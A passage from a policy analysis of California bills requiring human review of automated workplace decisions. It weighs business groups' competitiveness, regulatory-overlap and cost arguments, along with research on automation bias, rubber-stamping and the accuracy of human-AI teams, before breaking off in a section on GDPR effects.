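Opponents also argue that a state which regulates first puts its firms at a disadvantage. They say these firms pay for compliance or adopt useful software late, while rivals elsewhere do neither, so customers and investment move away. SHRM warned Newsom that businesses that fail to adopt these systems "risk falling behind". CalChamber argued that AB 1018's outside audits would make California "the most expensive jurisdiction for compliance". After the veto of SB 7, CalChamber (2025) offered to work on a "targeted approach" that would keep the state a global leader in innovation. None of these statements includes an estimate of how many sales or jobs California would lose.

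The competitiveness argument applies to fewer firms than the list of opponents suggests. The Western Carwash Association signed the request to veto SB 7, but a car wash in Fresno competes with others in Fresno, which would have to follow the same law. Restaurants, landlords and hospitals are mostly in the same position. Their costs and prices might rise, but a competitor in Texas could hardly take their customers. Food processors and manufacturers that sell nationally have a better case.

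Software companies are a special case because SB 947 places its duties on employers. A vendor in Texas that sells to a Californian employer therefore has to satisfy the same customer as a vendor in San Francisco. The law could shrink the Californian market for both, but it would not give the Texas vendor an advantage. AB 1018 also put duties on developers, though, and these might burden a young company that sells mainly in California more than a national one.

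CalChamber also objects to the number of different rules that could apply. California has 482 municipalities in 58 counties, and CalChamber asked senators to imagine that a quarter of the localities had their own rules on impact assessments, which would mean well over a hundred sets of rules. The example is hypothetical, but SB 947 does let cities and counties adopt stronger protections for workers. At the April hearing, a witness for the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, asked legislators to override local rules instead.

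The burden grows with the number of rules only if a single procedure can't satisfy them all. If one city requires a manager to review a dismissal and another requires a senior manager, a firm can use senior managers everywhere. This costs more than following the weaker rule, but the firm needs only one procedure. If each city requires its own form, deadline and audit, the costs add up. The same is true of differences between states.

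Researchers could test the competitiveness argument by comparing firms inside and outside California after July 2027, in industries that sell across state lines. If the California firms kept pace in investment and employment, the argument would be much weaker. The comparison would be difficult because California's wages, taxes and housing costs also affect where firms invest.

### Overlap with existing rules

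The Business Software Alliance (2026) made the fullest case for leaving the matter to existing law in a letter to Sen. Jerry McNerney opposing SB 947, dated 25 August 2026, five weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The alliance's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, which sells personnel software, so it represents companies that build these systems as well as companies that use them. The letter does not commit each member to every argument. In June the alliance had registered as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. By August it opposed the bill outright, although it thanked McNerney for amendments that included removing workers' right to sue.

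The alliance pointed out that California already had two sets of regulations on automated decisions at work. From 1 January 2027, one set, issued by the state's privacy agency, requires businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions, including dismissals, to give notice beforehand. They must also either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can change the decision.

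These duties do not apply if a person is genuinely involved from the start. That person must know how to interpret the output, must examine other relevant information and must have the authority to decide differently. A manager who merely signs what the software recommends would not meet this standard.

The other set, from the state's civil rights regulators, took effect on 1 October 2025. It bars employers from using automated systems that discriminate, even if the software only "facilitates" a human decision, and requires them to keep the relevant records for four years. Legislators were meanwhile considering AB 1018, which would add rights to correct personal data and to appeal.

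The alliance argued that SB 947 would add another set of definitions and triggers. For example, a manager might dismiss a worker mainly because of a score, after also checking the personnel file. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions might not apply, because a competent person was involved. The civil rights rules would apply because the software facilitated the decision, and SB 947 would apply because the manager relied primarily on the score. The employer would need to work out which rules applied to a single dismissal, and the alliance complained that the bill did not define when reliance becomes "primary".

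The alliance's most effective argument was that SB 947 would reopen a recent and deliberate choice by the privacy agency before anyone could see how it worked. An early draft of the agency's rule had covered technology that was a "key factor" in a human decision. The agency removed that wording to concentrate on riskier uses and make compliance simpler. Critics warned that employers could then rely heavily on software and keep a person involved only for show, but the agency declined to widen the rule. Its requirements for these decisions would have applied to businesses for only six months when SB 947 took effect.

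But this history also weakens the claim that existing law covers the harm. The alliance itself wrote that the difference between the two rules is "not an inadvertent gap". The agency chose not to regulate decisions in which a person takes part but relies heavily on the software, and SB 947 regulates some of them. SB 947 also forbids fully automated dismissals, which the privacy rules allow if the business gives notice and offers an opt-out or an appeal. The privacy rules apply only to businesses, while SB 947 covers counties and school districts too.

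Anti-discrimination law protects only some of the workers harmed by automated decisions. CalChamber's *Automated Decision-Making Tools* (January 2025) stressed that California's civil rights statutes apply whether a person or a machine discriminates. Those statutes help a worker whom software marks down because of her race, but not a delivery driver who loses his work because of a locked gate, since the software would treat any driver the same way.

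Business groups did not always want legislators to defer to the privacy agency. In the same paper, CalChamber called for laws that would stop state agencies "getting ahead of the Legislature and Governor" on automated decisions, and it objected to leaving such issues to unelected officials. By 2026 the alliance, Uber and Lyft were citing the agency's regulations as a reason for the legislature to hold back. These are different organisations, so none of them necessarily contradicted itself, but together they objected both to agencies acting first and to the legislature acting afterwards.

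The complaint that businesses face multiple rules is stronger than the claim that those rules duplicate one another. The June version of McNerney's bill tried to reduce the burden by letting employers that followed its notice and appeal provisions skip substantially similar ones in other state laws. But this exemption did not apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, the same businesses that must also follow the privacy agency's rules.

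Comparing the rules shows where they overlap, but only experience can show whether the older ones are enough. That depends on how many workers lose their jobs after a cursory or mistaken review and have no remedy under the privacy or civil rights rules. The case for waiting would fail if there were many such workers, and SB 947 would look unnecessary if there were hardly any. Staff of the Senate labour committee asked McNerney in April whether he had identified such gaps in the older rules.

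Newsom had also argued for waiting when he vetoed SB 7, writing that California should first "assess the efficacy" of the privacy regulations. He signed SB 947 before businesses had to comply with the relevant regulations. The alliance suggested no date or measure for deciding when the state had waited long enough. Without one, opponents could ask for more time whenever an agency revised its rules, and delay is one of the advantages that Bloomfield attributes to norm antipreneurs. A group that sincerely wanted evidence might also ask the state to wait, but it could easily say what evidence would satisfy it.

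### What the opponents would accept

CalChamber's coalition told both committees in 2026 that it did "appreciate concerns over employees being unfairly disciplined or terminated" based on automated tools alone, but objected that SB 947 was "not tailored to those scenarios". TechNet, a technology trade association, had signed the request to veto SB 7, and its representative also registered opposition to SB 947 in April.

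SHRM went further in its support for the principle. In its talking points on SB 947, it endorsed "meaningful human oversight" but wanted a narrower bill with clear standards for high-risk uses. In its letter about SB 7, it cited its own research, in which 80% of workers agreed that a person should always review AI "before implementation". It is unclear whether those workers meant a check on each decision or one before the employer introduces a tool. SHRM's nearly 340,000 members include many of the people who would carry out the reviews, so a human-decision requirement might give them more influence as well as more work.

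There is some evidence that the coalition meant what it said about dismissals. In its request for a veto of SB 7, it objected to the notices given before a system is used, the access to data and the inclusion of independent contractors. It also complained about investigations before a firm could end a contractor's work, but it did not object to human review before an employee's dismissal. It suggested limiting notices to high-risk decisions, such as dismissals, made with "little to no human involvement". Hoffman later told senators that the two sides had come "pretty close" in negotiating the text. The coalition still asked for a veto, which helped to defeat the whole bill, including the human review it had not opposed.

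CalChamber conceded much less on AB 1018. Legislators removed the bill's opt-out right in the summer of 2025, but CalChamber (2025) wrote in August that the notices and the rights to correct data and appeal also "must be deleted in full". It also wanted the bill to cover only systems that "fully replace human decision-making". With both changes, a bank could let software reject a loan application with no human involvement. The bank would have to check the software for bias, but the applicant would have no right to appeal under AB 1018.

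CalChamber argued that AB 1018 was about discrimination and that an appeal does not make a tool less discriminatory. It added that health insurers already have to offer appeals. This reasoning makes sense if bias is the only harm that matters, but it leaves out applicants whose files contain mistakes or who want someone to hear an explanation. The coalition accepted that a person should be involved when employees face dismissal, though it disputed the timing, but it asked legislators to delete the appeal that might have involved a person in decisions about borrowers and tenants.

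## Whether a human reviewer improves the decision

The unions expect a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, while CalChamber warns that people will bring their prejudices back into the decision. Some academics think both sides have a point. They argue that people usually supervise software badly and that a law requiring supervision can make a poor system look safe, but they do not conclude that software should decide alone.

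### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents on how public bodies should use algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research contradicted their shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, because people tend to reject good recommendations and follow bad ones. For example, American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

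Green thinks policies requiring human review can do harm as well as fail to help, because officials who should have to show that a system is accurate can point to the person checking it instead. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

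CalChamber could quote much of this against a bill like SB 947, but Green's remedy would not suit CalChamber. He rejects letting algorithms run without people and proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the role of people would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the software has proved. Trustworthy software could handle routine decisions that follow fixed rules. If the software were unreliable and the decision called for judgement, people would decide alone. In the cases between, people would decide by default, and the agency could give them software only after experiments showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge,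 Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Applied to dismissals, Green's process would probably demand more of employers than SB 947 does. Whether to forgive a good worker's lateness is a matter of judgement, so a manager would decide, and the employer would need evidence before showing that manager a score. But Green designed the process for government. A private firm has no city council to vote on its software, so a regulator or a union would have to take the council's place.

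### Automation bias

Much of Green's evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard signs that it is wrong. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

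Training does not seem to eliminate this problem. In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients after completing 20 hours of instruction on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, with a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

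In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a good system's should be, so they show how people respond to bad advice but not how much damage it does over a year's work. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice pushed participants' accuracy below their unaided level.

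Evidence from hiring is closer to the decisions that SB 947 covers. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The main candidates were equally qualified men whose names and club memberships signalled their race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations that they considered poor.

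These participants had every résumé in front of them, so a lack of information does not explain why they followed the software. But because the candidates were equally good, following it never meant choosing someone worse. A recruiter might resist more if the software preferred a plainly unqualified applicant.

Studies of real workplaces are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the lists were fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. They were choosing candidates rather than checking someone else's choice, which may explain why they did better than Wilson's participants. In medicine, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists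 received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier trained to tell their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot did little better than chance. This is evidence that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot, although the notes would look similar if they had ignored it.

### Rubber-stamping and the moral crumple zone

Sometimes the reviewer has no chance to disagree. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a process "quasi-automation" when it is effectively automated because the person in it only rubber-stamps the result. He lists seven signs. The person may have too little time, skill, support or information, may have to adapt to the system rather than the reverse, or may lack the authority to change the outcome. The seventh sign is that the person bears heavy legal liability, which suggests that they are there to take the blame.

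Time is the easiest of these to measure. Wagner cites an EU border agency estimate that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and he doubts that guards would get much longer to assess an algorithm's tip. He told Canadian MPs, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, about people who look over a decision for three to five seconds so that an organisation can say a human made it and avoid the rules on automated decisions.

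Automation bias and rubber-stamping can look identical in a personnel file, but they need different remedies. A manager who trusts an automated score too much might do better by making an initial decision before seeing it, while one who has 200 dismissals to approve by Friday needs fewer cases or more colleagues to share them.

If such a decision goes wrong, the manager may also take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that what they protect is the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of its cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of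 the water level, and plant managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but other people had chosen the system and given it to them to use.

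A rule requiring human decisions could leave a personnel manager to take the blame for a dismissal that software recommended. Once she has signed it, her employer can say that a person made the decision, and the software's vendor can say that its product only gave advice.

### People and software together

A reviewer could still be worth having if people and software together made fewer mistakes than either did alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

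The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One set of experiments used software that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. At recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, four points below the software alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

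The pattern is the same with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them not in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (an effect size of 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Results also varied greatly between experiments.

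In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model, while the rest used their usual resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

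People may also lose much of the benefit of a better model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised people's performance by 16 percentage points, and the much stronger GPT-4o raised it by 24. The gap between the two models was far larger when they worked alone. Both models date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so there are probably more tasks now on which adding a reviewer makes the result worse than the software's alone. In August 2026 the trade magazine Medical Economics published an article titled *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*

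These results apply only partly to employment. Researchers can check a diagnosis or the identification of a bird against a correct answer, but reasonable managers may disagree about whether someone deserved to be dismissed. The 2026 analysis also left out simple predictive models, the kind of software that produces many workplace scores.

### One thousand decisions

A human reviewer reduces errors when they correct more wrong decisions than they overturn right ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a person reviews them all. If the reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions but also overturns 4% of the 900 right ones, the review fixes 50 mistakes and introduces 36, leaving 86 instead of 100.

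If the software improves and the reviewer stays the same, the result changes:

| Software's error rate | Mistakes before review | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | Right decisions the reviewer spoils | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 32 | 132 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 39 | 49 |

Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. This is lower than *e* only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or, rearranged:

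*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

A reviewer who catches half of the software's errors but spoils 4% of its right decisions adds mistakes overall if the software's error rate is below 0.04 / 0.54, or about 7.4%. If the software errs 2% of the time, the same reviewer could spoil no more than about 1% of the right decisions and still break even. Approving everything can therefore leave fewer mistakes than conscientious review. In 1,000 decisions by software that errs 5% of the time, a manager who approves them all leaves 50 mistakes, while one who reviews them conscientiously leaves 63.

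Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the decisions a reviewer overturns must have been wrong. An employer could check this by auditing a sample of overturned decisions. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes a similar check, in which clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing AI advice. They rejected the advice in 104 of the 499 cases where it contradicted them, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104. The software may also have been wrong in some of the other 71, so the rejections did not necessarily do more harm than good. In hiring, the economist Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 service firms and found that managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to get worse hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), which reviews that study, cautions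 that the finding does not show that less human discretion is always better.

Changing any of three assumptions in the example could reverse the result. The first is that all mistakes are equally bad. Under a rule that covers only dismissals, the reviewer's mistakes consist of keeping people the firm had good reason to dismiss. If the software errs 5% of the time, review prevents 25 wrongful dismissals but causes 38 mistaken retentions, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful dismissal is at least about one and a half times as bad as a mistaken retention. At an error rate of 2%, it would have to be about four times as bad. Workers and employers will probably weigh these mistakes differently, since a wrongful dismissal harms the worker, while a mistaken retention harms the firm or sometimes a colleague on the same forklift shift.

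The example also assumes that the reviewer checks every decision. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Suppose the software gets 5% of 1,000 decisions wrong, but 30 of the 50 mistakes fall among the 100 decisions with the lowest confidence scores. A person who reviews only those 100 would correct 15 mistakes and spoil about three right decisions, cutting total mistakes from 50 to 38. This works only if the confidence scores are a good guide to the software's mistakes. It would also leave 900 decisions to software alone, which would violate a law requiring a person to confirm every dismissal.

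Finally, the reviewer's skill at catching mistakes may change as the software improves. The remaining mistakes may be harder to see, or they may mostly be the kind the unions describe, such as the locked gate that the delivery software never recorded. A manager could find those by asking the driver.

### What helps a reviewer

The driver's account gives a manager information that the software didn't have. The people judging hotel reviews had no such advantage, and they were worse at the task than the software. New facts may also partly explain why so many Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, since a patient or doctor who appeals can supply what was missing from the original request. SB 947's requirement for corroborating information follows the same logic.

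Reviewers also need time, and authority they can use in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, software that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. According to the public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society group pointed out that the register could not show caseworkers' working conditions. The participant said they might be short of time and might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check whenever they departed from the advice. Many reviewers will accept a recommendation if rejecting it takes much more work.

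Wagner would also look at how often reviewers disagree with the software, and treats a very low rate as a sign that they lack real authority. That test becomes less useful as software improves. If the software has an error rate of 2%, a perfect reviewer would overturn only 20 decisions in 1,000, and might appear to lack authority. Green objects to the test on other grounds, arguing that if a system needs frequent correction, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

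Training produces modest gains. In the hiring experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations became up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. The evidence on explanations of the software's advice is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Green is more hopeful about asking people to record a preliminary decision before they see the software's.

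Dividing the work may help more than asking a person to check all of it. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it could not show that the division caused the improvement. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a similar division on debt cases that a creditor can win because the debtor never responded. An AI assistant gave reviewers citations for each legal requirement, such as the debtor's address or the date of the last payment, and the reviewers judged whether the creditor had met it. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

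Software can also check people's decisions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food benefit programme. Caseworkers decide each claim, software flags possible errors before payment, and staff review the flagged cases. The researchers assumed that 80% of flags would be right and that staff would correct 80% of the real errors they reviewed. Nobody has shown that staff would correct that many, but with flags they would at least know where to look.

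### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

The claims to a hearing and to a person who can give reasons do not weaken as software improves, but people who rely on them may have to accept more mistakes. In the example, reviewing every decision of the better system raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 49. Review on request might add fewer mistakes, because the reviewer would see only contested cases and would hear the worker's side. But as Green notes, it comes after the harm has begun.

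Elish's work complicates the argument from answerability, because the people who bought the system and set the manager's workload may have more to explain than the manager who signed the dismissal. A law would have to apply to them too in order to produce real answers.

Green adds that accuracy and good supervision can't justify a system that people object to for other reasons. They may even make such a system harder to oppose. Suppose a warehouse's software times every pause a worker takes. An excellent reviewer would correct the timings and excuse the worker who stopped to help a colleague. But the reviewer would have no power to decide whether the firm should time pauses at all.

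## What human-decision rules cost and whether they slow innovation

In June 2025 CalChamber announced that SB 7 would cost California employers at least $524 million a year and possibly more than $1 billion, mostly in extra work for human resources staff. The estimate came from Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025). About 60% of the estimated cost was for showing workers their data, and the rest was for appeals over promotions and bonuses, which the bill no longer allowed by July. Although the bill was known for requiring human oversight, the estimate did not include the cost of having people check what software decides.

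### How the Chamber reached a billion dollars

Encina, a consultancy, made the estimate for a foundation affiliated with CalChamber. It assumed that 2% of the 10,748,750 people employed at California businesses with at least 50 staff would ask each year to see or correct the data an automated system held on them. It also assumed that each request would take 12 to 24 hours.

For promotions, Encina used a survey in which 31.5% of people had been promoted in the past year and applied that share to the same employees. For bonuses, it assumed that 80% of California's managers, finance staff and salespeople were eligible. It then assumed that 5% of each group would appeal and that each appeal would take 6 to 12 hours.

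Encina priced all this time at the average wage of a human resources manager, $186,896 a year, plus 30% for benefits. That comes to about $121 an hour. Multiplying the figures out gives the following costs:

| Work | People covered | Share who act | Hours each | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for data | 10,748,750 | 2% | 12–24 | $313.4m–$626.8m |
| Appeals over promotions | 3,385,856 | 5% | 6–12 | $123.4m–$246.8m |
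| Appeals over bonuses | 2,384,848 | 5% | 6–12 | $86.9m–$173.8m |
| Total | | | | $523.7m–$1,047.4m |

The table has no row for the human decision itself. SB 7 required a person to investigate before an employer disciplined or dismissed someone with the help of software, but Encina did not estimate the cost of that investigation. The appeals it does include are a kind of human review, but they concern promotions and bonuses. By 9 July 2025 the bill allowed appeals only over discipline, dismissal and deactivation, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That change removed 40% of Encina's total, and Encina had not estimated the cost of the appeals that remained.

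Some of the inputs are odd. The survey counted people who had won a promotion, who have little reason to appeal. It left out the people passed over, and there may well be more of them. Encina wrote that its totals excluded businesses with fewer than 50 employees, but its count of people eligible for bonuses starts from everyone in those occupations in the state. CalChamber described the 2% as including independent contractors, whereas Encina counted only employees. Encina also assumed that every employer with 50 or more staff used automated systems for these decisions, which must overstate the cost considerably.

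### The estimate under other assumptions

The request rate affects the estimate most, and Encina gave no source for it. Every additional percentage point adds between $157 million and $313 million. CalChamber called the estimate "decidedly conservative", and it may be. But few workers might request their data in a workplace where nobody is in dispute with the employer, and a union campaign could push the rate well above 2%.

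The wage is also high for work that is mostly collecting files. To illustrate what SB 7 might cost state agencies, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) assumed $150,000 a year for each extra employee, including benefits, while Encina assumed $242,965. The next table varies the request rate, then drops the appeals that were no longer in the bill, then applies the committee's lower pay figure.

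| Share requesting data | Encina's full calculation | Data requests only | Data requests only, at $150,000 per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $289m–$577m | $78m–$157m | $48m–$97m |
| 1% | $367m–$734m | $157m–$313m | $97m–$193m |
| 2% | $524m–$1,047m | $313m–$627m | $193m–$387m |
| 5% | $994m–$1,988m | $783m–$1,567m | $484m–$967m |

The two corrections cut the estimate by nearly two thirds if Encina's own 2% is used, though the remaining cost would still be substantial. But even the original total comes to $49 to $97 a year for each employee covered, which is unlikely to be a crippling burden on a typical firm.

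Large employers would probably not answer requests by hand for long. If 2% of employees made a request each year, a firm with 10,000 employees would receive 200 requests, which would take 2,400 hours at 12 hours each. Economists working for the state's privacy agency estimated that a business would need 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time to set up everything the agency's draft rules on automated decisions required, including a way for people to get information about a decision. The two sets of duties differ, but an employer facing thousands of hours of copying every year would have good reason to build a similar system. A firm with 50 employees might get one request a year, so it would have no such reason and would spend the 12 hours.

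Some employers would also have had part of this expense without SB 7, because California's privacy act already lets people obtain the personal information that covered businesses hold on them. Encina did not subtract the cost of answering those requests.

The cost of human decisions is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many dismissals depend on software, or how many of those a manager would have investigated anyway. If a review takes 6 to 12 hours, as Encina assumed for an appeal, a hypothetical 100,000 reviews would cost $73 million to $146 million at Encina's wage, or $45 million to $90 million at the committee's. The added cost would be close to nothing for an employer whose managers already investigate before they fire anyone, but nearly the full cost of the reviews for one whose managers have been signing lists without investigating.

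The two kinds of cost will probably also move in different directions. Software can compile a worker's records ever more cheaply, so the larger part of the Chamber's estimate should shrink, but an employer cannot hand the human review to software without breaking the rule.

### What the privacy agency expected its rules to cost

California state agencies must publish an economic assessment of any major regulation, so there are official figures for the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. These rules were part of a package that also covered cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments.

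Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated the cost of the first draft. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy act used automated decisions, so they calculated the cost if a quarter, half or all of them did. They assumed that a developer paid $91.14 an hour would need four to six hours a day for 60 working days to make each business compliant, which comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business. The average across the scenarios was $835 million in the first year, about a quarter of the $3.5 billion for the whole package. They expected costs of $125 million to $250 million a year after that.

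They based the number of hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about the audits and risk assessments. They made no separate estimate for the staff who would hear appeals or decide the cases of people who opted out. So although the state's economists and the Chamber's consultants were costing different rules by different methods, both left out the cost of the time a manager spends considering a case.

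CMC (2024), a consultancy that criticised the assessment on CalChamber's behalf, made a similar point. It objected that the assessment counted only wages and payments to contractors for tasks such as programming and audits, and left out the costs of how businesses and consumers would respond. The objection is fair, because if a tenth of a lender's applicants opted out, the lender would have to pay people to decide those applications, and an estimate of developer time doesn't include that expense.

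The estimated cost of the rules on automated decisions fell sharply after the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed them to technology that replaces human judgement. The *Final Statement of Reasons* estimated that the rules would affect 5,233 businesses, a tenth of the total, based on the agency's "knowledge and expertise". It put their cost at $447.7 million over ten years, or 9% of the cost of the whole package, which had dropped from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

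Nearly all of the fall in cost comes from covering fewer businesses. If each business still spent the draft's average, 5,233 businesses would spend about $143 million in the first year, 83% less than $835 million. When the agency put the narrower draft out for comment, the National Law Review (2025) reported that the whole package would cost about 64%, or $2.25 billion, less in the first year. Part of the later ten-year saving came from a correction to the cost of cybersecurity audits, which is unrelated to automated decisions.

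The agency counted no costs for businesses that were exempt because a competent person took a real part in their decisions. That is right if the person already worked there. But if a business hires people to stay exempt, their wages are a cost of the rule, and the agency's $447.7 million total excludes them.

### What the state itself would spend

Legislators also receive fiscal estimates, but these cover public spending and include little about costs to private employers. Based on similar bills, the Senate Committee on Appropriations (2026) expected SB 947 to cost the state's labour department at least millions of dollars a year. It could not estimate the cost to the courts, but noted that a courtroom costs about $10,500 a day to run. The committee made this assessment in May 2026, before legislators removed workers' right to sue from the bill. That change should mean fewer court cases.

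The estimate for SB 7 had been more detailed. The Labor Commissioner expected to spend about $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year afterwards, and warned that "more than a few dozen" complaints annually would cost more. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations thought a few dozen was probably too low for a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary earners. Encina assumed about 289,000 appeals and 215,000 requests for data. Complaints to the state should be far rarer than appeals to an employer, because they are a more drastic step. But half a million appeals and requests would be unlikely to produce only a few dozen complaints, so at least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong.

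*JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026), by the Colorado legislature's budget staff, lowered the estimate of the state's first-year cost for a 2026 bill on automated decisions from $100,403 to $46,190, enough for less than half of one full-time post.

### California's forecasts of investment and competition

The privacy agency's assessment also contains the nearest thing to an official forecast of the harm that the Chamber warned about, and it seems at first to support the Chamber. Behnke and colleagues modeled how the first draft's costs and benefits would affect the California economy. In their model, a direct cost of $3.5 billion in 2027 leads to $31 billion less investment and 98,000 fewer jobs that year, because investors react strongly to lower profits.

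In the model, investment then recovers, and by 2036 it is $257 billion, or nearly 36%, higher than it would have been without the rules. The California Department of Finance (2024) accepted the general method but questioned the results. It noted that the assessment called an initial 5.5% fall in the state's investment "small", and it asked why the rules would affect investment so strongly, either at the start or over ten years.

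Neither the slump nor the boom is much evidence about the effects of requiring human decisions. The boom comes from savings on cybercrime, which the economists credited to the audits and risk assessments. The same is true of the benefits in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which estimates $282 billion in benefits over ten years and $4.8 billion in costs, so that ratio is little evidence for human review. The 98,000 jobs figure is also weak evidence against it, since audits made up more than half of the $3.5 billion.

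Behnke and colleagues expected some customers to go to firms in other states. They estimated that the most affected sectors would lose less than 0.1% of revenue a year, but said they lacked the data to predict what would happen to individual firms. They also expected firms whose existing practices were restricted to invest in new products to make up for lost business, though they did not measure this. CalChamber's prediction of a chilling effect on innovation is no better supported.

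### What happened under the GDPR

Europe has a longer record to study. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted solely automated decisions since it took effect in May 2018. Most of the changes economists have measured since then were bad for business.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. The number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in the average deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison covers only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

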